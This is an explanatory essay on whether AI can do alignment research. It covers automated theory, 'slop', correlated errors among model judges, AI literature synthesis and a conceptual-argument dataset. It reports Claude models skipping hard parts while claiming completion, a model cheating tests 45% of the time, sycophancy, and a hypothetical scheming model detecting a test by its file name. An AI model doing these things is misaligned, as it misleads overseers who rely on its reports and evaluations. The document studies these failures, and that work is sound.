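The most hopeful theorists are at Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving, the mathematician Daniel Murfet and others launched in June 2026 to work on alignment theory with heavy use of AI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* repeats the group's main reason for starting now, that the best AI systems can now make "nontrivial theoretical progress". Irving told 80,000 Hours that theory may be easier to automate than experiments, because a proof is either correct or not. Resolution was using these claims to recruit and raise money, so it had an interest in making them. It also had to persuade a funder, which committed $108 million outright and another $52 million if the group meets its hiring goals and needs the computing power.

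Resolution's founders agree with the sceptics about what current models lack. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Human researchers learn this through long experience and close mentoring, and current models certainly can't match the best of them. The group therefore plans to rely on people's judgement about what to pursue and to use AI for informal mathematics and experiments. Researchers would use proofs and experiments as separate filters for false progress, and have models from different developers check one another's work. The founders expect people and AI to take turns, gradually building up a large body of work. In AI's recent successes on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, by contrast, a system could work alone through a long list of precise questions. The founders are not confident that their plan will succeed in time,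 partly because mistakes are very hard to catch in work that depends on taste.

Irving is more optimistic about definitions than this might suggest. He told 80,000 Hours that alignment is at most about 25 years old and that very few people have tried to define its central concepts. One example is personas, the clusters of related traits that models pick up from human text. Researchers have studied them experimentally for only a year or two, and nobody has spent a decade on the theory. He therefore thinks people with a great deal of AI help could find some of the right definitions fairly easily. This is compatible with what Wentworth and Lorell report, because an assistant that never proposes a good definition could still make the search much faster by quickly working out the consequences of each one that a person proposes.

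### Whether the gap is closing

The same pattern appears outside alignment. UK AISI lists tasks that are hard to verify among the main limitations of current AI, but notes that models already match human experts in some areas where results are easy to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI performance on these two kinds of task. They note that most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks with an easily checked result. Their project, CRUX, instead gives agents long, messy tasks, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents produced.

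This is better evidence than a theorist's impression, because people other than the users judged finished work. It is still indirect, since the papers were about AI research in general, and a paper with a good central idea can fail because of poor experiments or muddled writing. Reviewers also reject many human papers. The results show that agents could not yet carry a project from an open question to an acceptable paper, which is harder than helping a theorist who is in charge of the project. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation regularly with newer models.

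Irving disagrees with them about the trend. He accepts that models are better at tasks with checkable results, but he thinks their judgement on other tasks lags by less than a few years. He also complained to 80,000 Hours that there is too little data, and he would like to see curves that confirm or refute the common impression that models are improving quickly on checkable tasks and stagnating on the rest. He expects AI companies to narrow the gap by collecting training data for tasks that are harder and harder to check, and by having models judge one another's answers during training. Both methods change the weights, so neither would help an assistant whose weights were already frozen.

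## The view that convincing but wrong work is the main danger

When an assistant gave Wentworth and Lorell sentences that made no sense, they noticed, and lost only the time it took to read them. Wentworth worries more about slop, meaning work that looks good but has faults nobody notices. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that slop is more likely than deliberate deception to make AI-assisted alignment fail. If he is right, an assistant whose wrong answers persuade experts could do more harm than one they know to be useless.

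### How slop could mislead a laboratory

Wentworth imagines a laboratory that has built roughly human-level AI and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces a proposal that looks fine at first glance. The alignment team can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without building one, and all its experience is with much weaker systems. The team decides it has solved the problem, the laboratory goes ahead, and nobody finds the mistake until it is too late.

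He describes several variants. A sycophantic AI might supply clever arguments for ideas the team already likes. The team might ask the AI to attack its own proposal and get a discussion that sounds thorough but has a fatal gap, because arguments that satisfy the team are much easier to find than a solution. Even if someone establishes that the AI isn't scheming, its honest advice can still be wrong. Buck Shlegeris, a leading proponent of research on controlling AI that deliberately sabotages its users, replied that such sabotage is dangerous enough to deserve a substantial share of safety research.

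Another reader objected that people would also give the AI problems with checkable answers. If it solved old puzzles in physics or biology, they would know it could produce more than slop. Wentworth answered that he expected the same AI to make real breakthroughs in those fields and produce slop in alignment. When work is hard to verify, the evaluators whose scores guide reinforcement learning have predictable biases, and work that appeals to those biases can score higher than good work. Events since then partly fit his prediction. AI has proved famous conjectures, while expert reviewers rejected the open-ended research papers that agents wrote for Kapoor and colleagues. But the reviewers weren't fooled, so the papers are not examples of the convincing slop he fears most.

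Demski (2025) took up the argument in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*. When he asked models for new proofs, the results looked plausible, but on close reading some step would assume what he wanted to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him for a little while, and he needed even longer to find the holes in proofs by OpenAI's o1. A proof assistant would reject such a circular step, and he planned to fall back on machine-checkable proofs if he could no longer find the errors himself. Conceptual writing, such as an essay on what shutdown means, can't be checked this way.

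A commenter told Demski that an AI that produces slop is an AI that doesn't work very well, so it would be as bad at building a superintelligence as at aligning one. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change improves an AI in the short term, and discard the changes that don't. They can't easily test its long-term effects, so mistakes about those go uncorrected. He had watched a developer call a new programming tool magic and then lose almost all enthusiasm within a few hours. He expects the same disappointment to take months or years with better tools.

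More recently, Ryan Greenblatt described his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). On long, difficult tasks, the models often skipped the harder parts and reported that they had finished. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. So a model can fail to mention a fault that it is able to recognise. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded the models for appearing to succeed on tasks that graders could not check well, and he doesn't think they intended sabotage.

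Greenblatt also asked fresh copies of the model to review the work. This helped, but some write-ups still misled the reviewers into believing that a model had done things it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewers exactly what kind of cheating to look for. On conceptual and writing tasks, the models hardly seemed to try. This is one person's account of models that are no longer the best, on tasks near the limit of their ability. Greenblatt thought the problem had about a 70% chance of shrinking greatly within a year on tasks like his. But he thought it was very likely to persist where experts often disagree and where checking an answer is not much easier than producing it, as is true of most conceptual alignment research.

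Wentworth's story ends with a laboratory building a superintelligence, which a halt would forbid. A halt would give critics more time to find mistakes, but it would also give researchers more time to build on the ones critics haven't found. MIRI's drafters suggest making a long record of success a condition for lifting a halt, and slop could make an unsuccessful field appear to have one.

### Tasks that people judge badly

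In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make the argument more systematically. All four worked at UK AISI, including Irving, who has high hopes for AI in alignment theory. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next and decide whether it is safe to use. That decision depends on an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming. They argue that such an assessment could be confident, persuasive and badly wrong even if every agent involved was trying to help.

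They place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether someone has met them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a paper's results imply. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied did work close to the crisp end, because public benchmarks already measured the faults the agents were trying to fix. Judging what a good benchmark score implies about a model's behaviour in the world is a fuzzy task.

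Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but most people can recognise one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is systematically flawed. In the shutdown example, a mathematician can check the algebra, but whether the definition captures what people mean by accepting shutdown is a fuzzy question. That question is hard to supervise if readers tend to overlook the same cases, such as the one where the agent leaves the button broken.

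The history of science has many such failures of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovers from such errors because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think that this works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that alignment can't safely rely on it at all. People might discover that a safety assessment was overconfident only after they release a misaligned AI.

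### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect those of AI agents to be harder to find.

The most general reason is that developers train models partly on human judgements, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that human judges miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, reviewers catch 90, and training teaches it to avoid those 90. The work has improved, but the 10 undetected errors remain, and reviewers who now find no errors may wrongly conclude that there are none. The problem is worse if the model also learns to make bad work look good, as Greenblatt suspects. Bowkis and colleagues note that cheating rises on harder tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Such cheating is still fairly easy to catch, but they expect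 this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the file name and behave well during the test. Anyone who noticed this could fix it in seconds, but few reviewers check file names. In conceptual work, an otherwise expert essay might define shutdown and then, halfway through, change the meaning of a key term in the definition without saying so. If the assistant's weights were frozen, reviewers could at least learn which mistakes it tends to make.

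Volume makes both problems worse. Agents can produce far more research than people can, so even a low error rate leads to more errors in total, and reviewers feel pressure to read quickly. At present, people design most of the measurements, and agents try to improve the scores. Once agents design measurements too, a flaw in one measurement may affect every later study that uses it.

People may be unable to follow some arguments that use unfamiliar concepts or rely on patterns a model learned from more data than anyone could read. A proof assistant can check a theorem that nobody understands, but no comparable tool can check an argument about whether the theorem matters. This concern applies mainly to using very capable agents to align superintelligence. It applies less to an assistant that stays near its present level, though researchers would still have to set aside or take on trust any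 argument they couldn't follow.

The remaining reason is that AI research is more correlated than human research. Agents often share weights, training data and training methods, so one misconception can appear in many papers. This can lead to a wrong conclusion even if none of the papers contains a mistake.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten might assume, for example, the persona selection model, the theory that training mostly selects and refines one of the characters a model has learned from human text. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers could be weaker than it looks.

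Suppose a researcher starts at even odds that the model is scheming. Each paper is certain to come out favourable if the model is not scheming, and has a one-in-two chance of doing so if it is. A favourable paper is therefore twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that a scheming model gets ten favourable results is

(1/2)^10 = 1/1024.

For a model that isn't scheming, the chance is 1. The researcher started at even odds, so the probability of scheming is now

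(1/1024) / (1/1024 + 1) ≈ 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rest on one assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten come out favourable whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that a scheming model gets ten favourable results is then

0.8 × (1/1024) + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.201,

and the probability that the model is scheming is

0.201 / (0.201 + 1) ≈ 17%.

The chance of scheming is now about 17%, which is about 170 times as high as before, although the researcher has read the same ten papers. The favourable results have raised the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to about 33%. If it is false, the papers are not evidence about the model and the chance of scheming is still 50%, and half of 33% is about 17%.

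More papers of the same kind barely help. The first five bring the probability of scheming down to about 18%, and no number of further papers would bring it below 16.7%. Examining the assumption would be far more useful. If that reduced the chance that it is false from 20% to 2%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 2%.

The result is worse if papers sometimes reach unfavourable results about models that aren't scheming. Suppose each paper has an 80% chance of coming out favourable if the model isn't scheming and a 40% chance if it is. A favourable paper is still twice as likely if the model isn't scheming, so ten independent papers would again bring the probability of scheming down to 0.1%. But if the papers share the assumption, the probability is about 41%. Ten favourable results out of ten would be surprising if the assumption were true, even for a model that isn't scheming,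 so getting them suggests that the assumption is false.

This calculation is easy because the researcher knows the shared assumption and how likely it is to be false. In practice, some shared assumptions are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. Comparing papers in pairs won't always reveal them, because a group can be correlated even if no two of its members are. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this couldn't happen would fail at the same time.

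An assistant could write ten essays defending a definition of shutdown, each with a different line of reasoning, and all ten could assume that the agent can't rewrite its own goals. Because the essays share that assumption, they would support the definition much less than a reader who found them all convincing might think.

### What human research does no better

One reply is that human researchers have the same faults. They too learn from the same books, follow fashions and write to please reviewers. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 programmers from two universities wrote the same program without communicating. Most of the versions sometimes failed, and they failed at the same time significantly more often than if their errors had been independent. Researchers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes, so that a vote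 among their programs would hide most of them.

The commenter on *Anti-Slop Interventions?* similarly argued that some human researchers already wrongly believe they have solved alignment, without AI persuading them. Demski answered that much depends on whether AI admits what it doesn't know. An assistant that says "I don't know" leaves researchers where they were, whereas convincing slop may make them stop looking for a solution.

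The record of human researchers weakens the claim that AI makes alignment research less trustworthy. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons for that claim but no measured comparison, and they say only that AI research could contain more errors than equivalent human research. But the human record doesn't make AI work safer to rely on, because the people checking it would share blind spots with one another.

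Scientists cope with unreliable work partly by trusting it less, and readers of AI work could do the same. A researcher who knew that much AI work was slop might treat each of the ten papers as only 1.1 times as likely to appear if the model isn't scheming as if it is, instead of twice as likely. Ten favourable papers would then lower the probability of scheming from 50% to only 28%, whereas a single fully trusted paper would lower it to 33%. This discounting protects against false confidence, but it wastes most of the value of sound papers. Slop would then do harm mainly by depriving researchers of help, and how much help they lost would depend on how well they could tell good AI work from bad.

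### Models from different developers

Researchers could also use models from several developers, as Resolution plans to do. This would help if the models made different mistakes. In the example above, suppose that five papers rest on one assumption and the other five on an unrelated one, and that each assumption has a 20% chance of being false. The probability of scheming then falls from 17% to about 5%.

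Studies of tasks with known answers suggest that changing developers provides much less independence than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different developers, were each right 91–93% of the time on one benchmark. But they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always fail together. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the study estimates the equivalent number of independent judges as

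n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4.

Three agreeing judges provide less evidence than two independent ones would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models from seven families provided only about as much evidence as two independent votes.

Better models may make this worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 130 models and found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. When models share mistakes, a majority vote can be less reliable than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

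Mixing models still helps somewhat. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had several AI-written programs vote on each result. With five programs, voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. It achieved less than 30% of that improvement when all the programs came from the same model. A panel of copies of one frozen assistant would therefore be a particularly weak check.

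A weaker model may be the most useful partner for a strong one. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation, 0.07, between the errors of leading models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six leading ones roughly doubled the number of effective judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate than the larger mixed panel. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared as many errors as one from the same family, and that the useful differences came from pairing a reluctant judge with a decisive one. That study compared only six arrangements, but it too suggests that researchers should choose models by measuring how they err, not by who developed them.

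Nobody can measure this directly for most conceptual arguments, since the right answers are unknown. Mixing models also cannot remove one kind of error. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that when several models check software against a specification, none of them wrote it or can question it. Similarly, if a researcher asks five models whether an agent meets a faulty definition of shutdown, all five may correctly answer yes. Using models from several developers therefore protects better against one model's mistakes than against a wrong assumption in the question or in the literature that all the models learned from.

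### A few results in place of many papers

A third way to reduce the danger is to rely on less evidence. If one experiment could settle whether a model was scheming, nobody would have to work out how hundreds of papers depend on one another. An agent could select the few most important papers, but then people would have to trust its selection. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more ambitious method, which they call compactification. From time to time, an agent would write a few new research outputs that captured what a large body of work had found. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would indicate how good the compact version was.

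This would solve the problem of volume fairly well, because people could read a handful of results closely. It could also make shared assumptions easier to spot. An assumption scattered through the methods sections of 200 papers is easy to miss, but a good summary might state it once, where a critic could attack it. However, the score measures agreement with the original papers, not truth. If all of them relied on the same false assumption, a summary that repeated it would predict their conclusions very well.

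Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification as a research direction but don't report testing it. They would also like to train agents to do it better. That would be impossible with frozen weights, but researchers could still have an assistant write many versions and keep the one with the highest score. In theoretical work, a short theorem can sometimes replace many experiments, and anyone can read its assumptions in the statement. Someone still has to judge whether those assumptions hold for real AI systems, and an assistant's argument that they do could itself be slop.

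## How reliable AI literature synthesis is

Slop should be easier to catch in a literature review than in an original argument, because readers can compare each claim with the paper it cites. Even theorists who find assistants useless for new ideas value them as search tools. But checking the citations doesn't reveal relevant papers the assistant missed, and a reader who checks every claim saves much less time.

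### From a question to a summary

To survey a topic, an assistant writes search queries for a search engine or a database of papers. Many systems use another model to rank the results by relevance. The assistant opens the most promising ones, which adds their text to its prompt, and writes a summary with citations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system called OpenScholar, which follows these steps on a large collection of open-access papers and then evaluates its own draft. "Deep research" tools repeat these steps many times. According to *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026), a system that read a whole paper and kept following up its references found roughly ten times as much of the relevant literature as keyword searches did.

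An AI assistant can make mistakes at each step of a literature synthesis. Its search misses papers that use different words from the query or that it can't open. When reading, it may treat a passing remark as a finding. When writing, it draws on its weights as well as the pages in its prompt, so it may cite a paper for a claim that came from somewhere else. It may also mistake repeated citations of one experiment for independent agreement.

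Earlier studies found high error rates. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues (2025) that 50–90% of the answers from seven models were not fully supported by their cited sources. Tang and colleagues (2025) found that at most 52% of the references that models produced matched a real article. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran their own test in the summer of 2026 and found almost no invented references, but many errors that are harder to notice.

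### A test on 102 known articles

In 2025, Schultz and two coauthors published a review of how meteorologists use the term "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. They had collected 102 articles containing the phrase and recorded how each one used it, so Al Kalbani and colleagues could count what an assistant missed.

Five tools searched for the articles. Codex, a coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42, and ChatGPT found 40 with the same model. Gemini named 16, and two tools running Claude Opus 5 found 15 and 7. Together they found 57. If the tools had missed articles independently of one another, they would have found about 78, so running several assistants helped less than one might hope. (Gemini reported another 19 articles without naming them, some of which may have been new.)

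Much of the shortfall came from limited access to articles rather than from the models. After a login to a university library, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79, up from 15. The login gave the agents access to subscription articles and to websites that had blocked them. For example, the American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website had blocked Claude Code. The models' weights were the same before and after the login, so a frozen assistant could gain just as much from better access.

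Codex, Claude and Google's NotebookLM then received all 102 articles. Each recognized the 18 that discuss the plume at length, but also wrongly put many of the other 84 in that group. Codex did this with 66 articles and Claude with 34. The tools quoted the articles much more reliably than they classified them. Every quotation in Codex's and Claude's tables was accurate, while NotebookLM altered 7 of its 101.

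Finally, the tools wrote syntheses, which two experts rated without knowing which tool had written each one. Both experts scored every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight, but they disagreed on the size of the gap. The independent expert gave all three between 2.3 and 2.5 out of 5 for insight, while Schultz gave Claude's a 4.2. The instructions may have limited the tools' insight, because they penalized unsupported claims and didn't ask for interpretation.

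All three tools overstated how far the literature agreed, although they were told not to claim a consensus without evidence, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". One synthesis described the plume as warm, moist air, whereas the original 1968 definition describes it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several articles make the same mistake, so a reader who checked the claim against its sources would have found support for it. NotebookLM also attributed a sentence from a referee's comment on a manuscript to the paper itself.

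This test covered one topic and ran each tool once, and newer models have come out since. Human reviews are also an imperfect standard. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, an AI judge gave a rating of at least moderately relevant to only 51% of the papers that human authors had cited, compared with 86–88% for the best automated rankings. The human authors may have cited some papers for good reasons that the judge couldn't see.

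Published scores can mislead too. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the measure "citation recall" covers only sentences that already have a citation, so a review that left out half the field could get a perfect score. Another benchmark compares AI reviews with 205 human ones, but checks their citations only against titles and abstracts.

### Answers that were already in print

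Mathematics offers a clearer test, because a published solution either exists or doesn't. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the many problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. On the site, "open" means roughly that someone has searched for a published solution and not found one. Sawhney and Sellke, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), note that the problems come from many disorganized sources and mathematicians have wasted effort on some that others had already solved. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten of the "open" problems.

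*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger attempt at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open. It returned 212 answers marked as possibly correct. Human graders reached a verdict on 200 and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those answered the question Erdős had meant to ask.

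Eight of those 13 answers were already in the literature. Aletheia found the published solutions to five of these problems and worked out solutions to the other three that people later found in print. The remaining five answers seemed new, but the team's experts thought none of them was worth a paper on its own. So most of the useful results came from searching, which was valuable because human mathematicians had missed the same papers. For example, an offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the problems, apparently without its authors having noticed.

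The hardest step for the human experts was finding out whether a solution already existed. At one point they counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they and outside experts searched further. One of the problems with a rediscovered solution, which another group had also solved with AI, is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. Feng and colleagues found no sign in Aletheia's logs that it had copied the three rediscovered solutions, but it could have absorbed them during training. They call this risk "subconscious plagiarism", and checking a proof by computer can't reveal it.

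The problem persisted as AI worked on more of the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) includes a later tally, in which comparable earlier work was found only afterwards for about a fifth of the AI solutions where people played no significant part.

### Earlier ideas without credit

On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its Astra model, which also wrote computer-checked proofs. A dispute over credit followed. Two complaints received most of the attention, and one is better founded than the other.

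The stronger one concerns sphere packing, the question of how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, objects that OpenAI presented a way of using the Mellin transform (a standard tool for rewriting functions) as its own innovation. He says the method had appeared prominently in a 2016 paper, which he wrote with a collaborator, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A Google search for the obvious terms had returned that paper first. OpenAI's manuscript, *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, does cite another paper Miller co-wrote, on packing in 24 dimensions.

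Miller suggests that either OpenAI was careless or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it could no longer trace its sources. People prepared the manuscripts with the model, so the omission doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates.

The other complaint concerns the first proof that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, and it is sofic if shufflings of finite sets can approximate every finite part of it. OpenAI's announcement said there had been no progress on the problem for at least a decade, a claim the company withdrew two days later. Fournier-Facio (2026), in *A torsion-free non-sofic group*, writes that the key step of the proof builds crucially on a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a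 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. But the Rényi Institute (2026), where Kun works, says the manuscript itself names both results as its main inputs. Fournier-Facio also told Scientific American that the people behind the manuscript had done their best to give credit, and he blamed the publicity.

He still considers the key step new. He writes that experts who knew the 2019 paper could probably have proved it, but might not have thought to state it. So the model found a useful intermediate statement by itself, although people had posed the overall question more than 25 years earlier.

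AI may also produce a correct result without the context that would make it useful. A literature synthesis should supply that context by explaining how the result fits with other work. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses a third result, which starts where his own 2016 paper stopped. He spent about an hour asking ChatGPT whether some broader theory would have made the approach an obvious one to try, and what else the approach could be used to prove. He still had no idea afterward.

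Another dispute involved unpublished work. When OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether the company had learned of the approach from his research with Levent Alpöge. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI said it had not accessed their data, but it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A frozen model couldn't learn from new drafts in this way, though it would keep whatever it had learned before the freeze.

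In alignment research, missing citations would cause problems even if nobody cared who had an idea first. Readers use citations to find objections that others have raised. If an assistant restates an old argument without its source, readers may also mistake it for independent support.

### Searching the alignment literature

Much of the alignment literature is free to read, so subscriptions should be less of an obstacle than they were in meteorology. Vocabulary is a bigger obstacle. The tools in the Spanish plume test had an exact phrase to search for, and alignment researchers often don't. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a guide to a year's work with about 800 links, lists papers and posts on shutdown under six different headings, with titles that mention off-switches, shutdownable agents and shutdown resistance. It also lists a safety case based on "corrigibility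 as a singular target" and a post criticizing that proposal, *Serious Flaws in CAST*. A title search for the full phrase would find the safety case but miss the post, because the post's title uses only the abbreviation.

Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links from research archives, forums and newsletters, then had a language model filter them and assign them to research areas. The model left systematic gaps, so people reviewed the filtered list, reclassified the entries and added many more by hand. The team also tried having AI revise the categories to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good", so although AI saved labour on sorting, people decided how to categorise the field. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, and asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

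Some errors got through anyway. A commenter whose group's work appeared in the review reported that three of the papers it listed had invented titles but correct links. A listed critique of the group's work didn't seem to exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The commenter suspected a language model of causing the errors. The team told another reader that people had written the whole review, but according to the review's methods section, language models extracted details of the papers and helped with the final formatting, which could explain the false titles. The correction appeared in a comment, so a search limited to papers and posts would miss it.

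The team warns that its coverage of critiques is probably poor. This is a serious gap for conceptual work, because weak proposals can look sound when the known objections to them are missing.

### What a synthesis adds to a conceptual problem

A good synthesis can save a theorist from repeating an earlier failure, such as defining shutdown behavior in a way that lets an agent leave a broken shutdown button unrepaired. To do this, the assistant has to find the objection, even if it was published under a different name, and recognize that it applies to the theorist's definition.

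The Spanish plume test suggests that assistants would often get this wrong. Some meteorologists use "Spanish plume" to mean a stream of air, and others use it to mean the wider weather pattern. When the tools recorded which meaning each article used, they matched the experts' record for 64% to 75% of the articles, depending on the meaning. At that rate, about three entries in a table of ten definitions of shutdown would be wrong. A theorist could reduce the risk by asking for a quotation and page number with every entry. A simple program can then check that the quotations are real, and the theorist can judge whether the assistant interpreted them correctly.

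Assistants can also identify gaps in the research. Codex and Claude proposed research topics close to those in the human review, including the need to settle what counts as a Spanish plume. But the instructions had steered them towards the confusion over the term, so the test doesn't show that they would have noticed it by themselves.

Meteorologists can settle such a confusion by going back to the original definition and checking claims about the air against measurements. The first published definition of accepting shutdown doesn't have that authority and may be a bad one. A synthesis can show that five proposals all fail in the same situation, but someone still has to argue about whether that situation matters. A search also can't find a decisive objection that nobody has thought of yet.

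## How well models judge and make conceptual arguments

After collecting the published objections to a definition, a theorist has to decide which ones succeed and look for others that nobody has raised. An assistant might help with both tasks, but its skill is hard to measure because conceptual questions have no answer key. Cooper and colleagues address this by having experts rate arguments and testing whether models give similar ratings.

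### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody can mark a model right or wrong for its opinion of utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Cooper and colleagues think people can still judge an argument about it, especially if they can see what it is a reply to. In their example, Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob raises two objections. One is that consequences aren't all that matters, since people's intuitions about whether an action is wrong often depend on more than its results. The other is that the theory has problems when amounts of well-being are infinite.

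Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism could agree that both objections are sensible, that the first attacks something more central to the theory, and that the second is harder to dispute. If Alice had said she was considering only finite cases, they would agree that the second objection hardly mattered. Cooper and colleagues find some support for this approach in philosophy textbooks, which mostly teach arguments.

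Each entry in their dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), contains a position, a critique of that position, and at least one expert's ratings of the critique. Positions range from one line to a long essay. The version they described in September 2025 had 951 critiques of 442 positions. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

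The positions come from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources. Models wrote roughly half of the critiques in the 2025 version. Topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, which announced an early release, said that only a small minority of the entries were then about AI safety or decision theory. The team planned to raise that share. A high score on LMCA is therefore more direct evidence about philosophical argument in general than about arguments over alignment.

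Experts give each critique seven ratings between 0 and 1. The two most important are centrality, meaning how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength, meaning how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying them gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose someone argues that an agent will accept shutdown for either of two independent reasons, and gives each reason a 50% chance of holding. The chance that at least one holds is 75%. An objection that completely refuted one reason would lower this to 50%, which is a third less, so its centrality is 1/3. If the objection only halved the chance that the reason holds, its strength would be 0.5 and the product would be

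1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The chance of accepting shutdown would then fall from 75% to 62.5%, which is indeed a sixth less.

Several rules in the rubric deal with objections that sound better than they are. A critic gets no credit for pointing out that most philosophers disagree, or for saying that a policy may have disadvantages without naming one. If a position has two equally plausible readings, a critique that refutes only one gets a very low score. But a critic who finds an obvious loophole in an alignment technique can score highly, even if the loophole is easy to close. For example, pointing out that an agent could lock the door to the room containing its off button would count as a strong critique of the simplest definition of accepting shutdown.

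### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

In one entry, the position offers a supposed counterexample to the philosophical claim that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look factual, and the conclusion follows from them.

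The first critique in the entry objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". But the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone could accept it and still think that Bertie has no duty to marry anyone. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Another critique attacks the second premise, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. This premise implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

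Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 and called it excellent. The table compares its ratings with Emery Cooper's.

| Rating | Meaning | Cooper | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | Share of the critique that is true | 0 | 1 |
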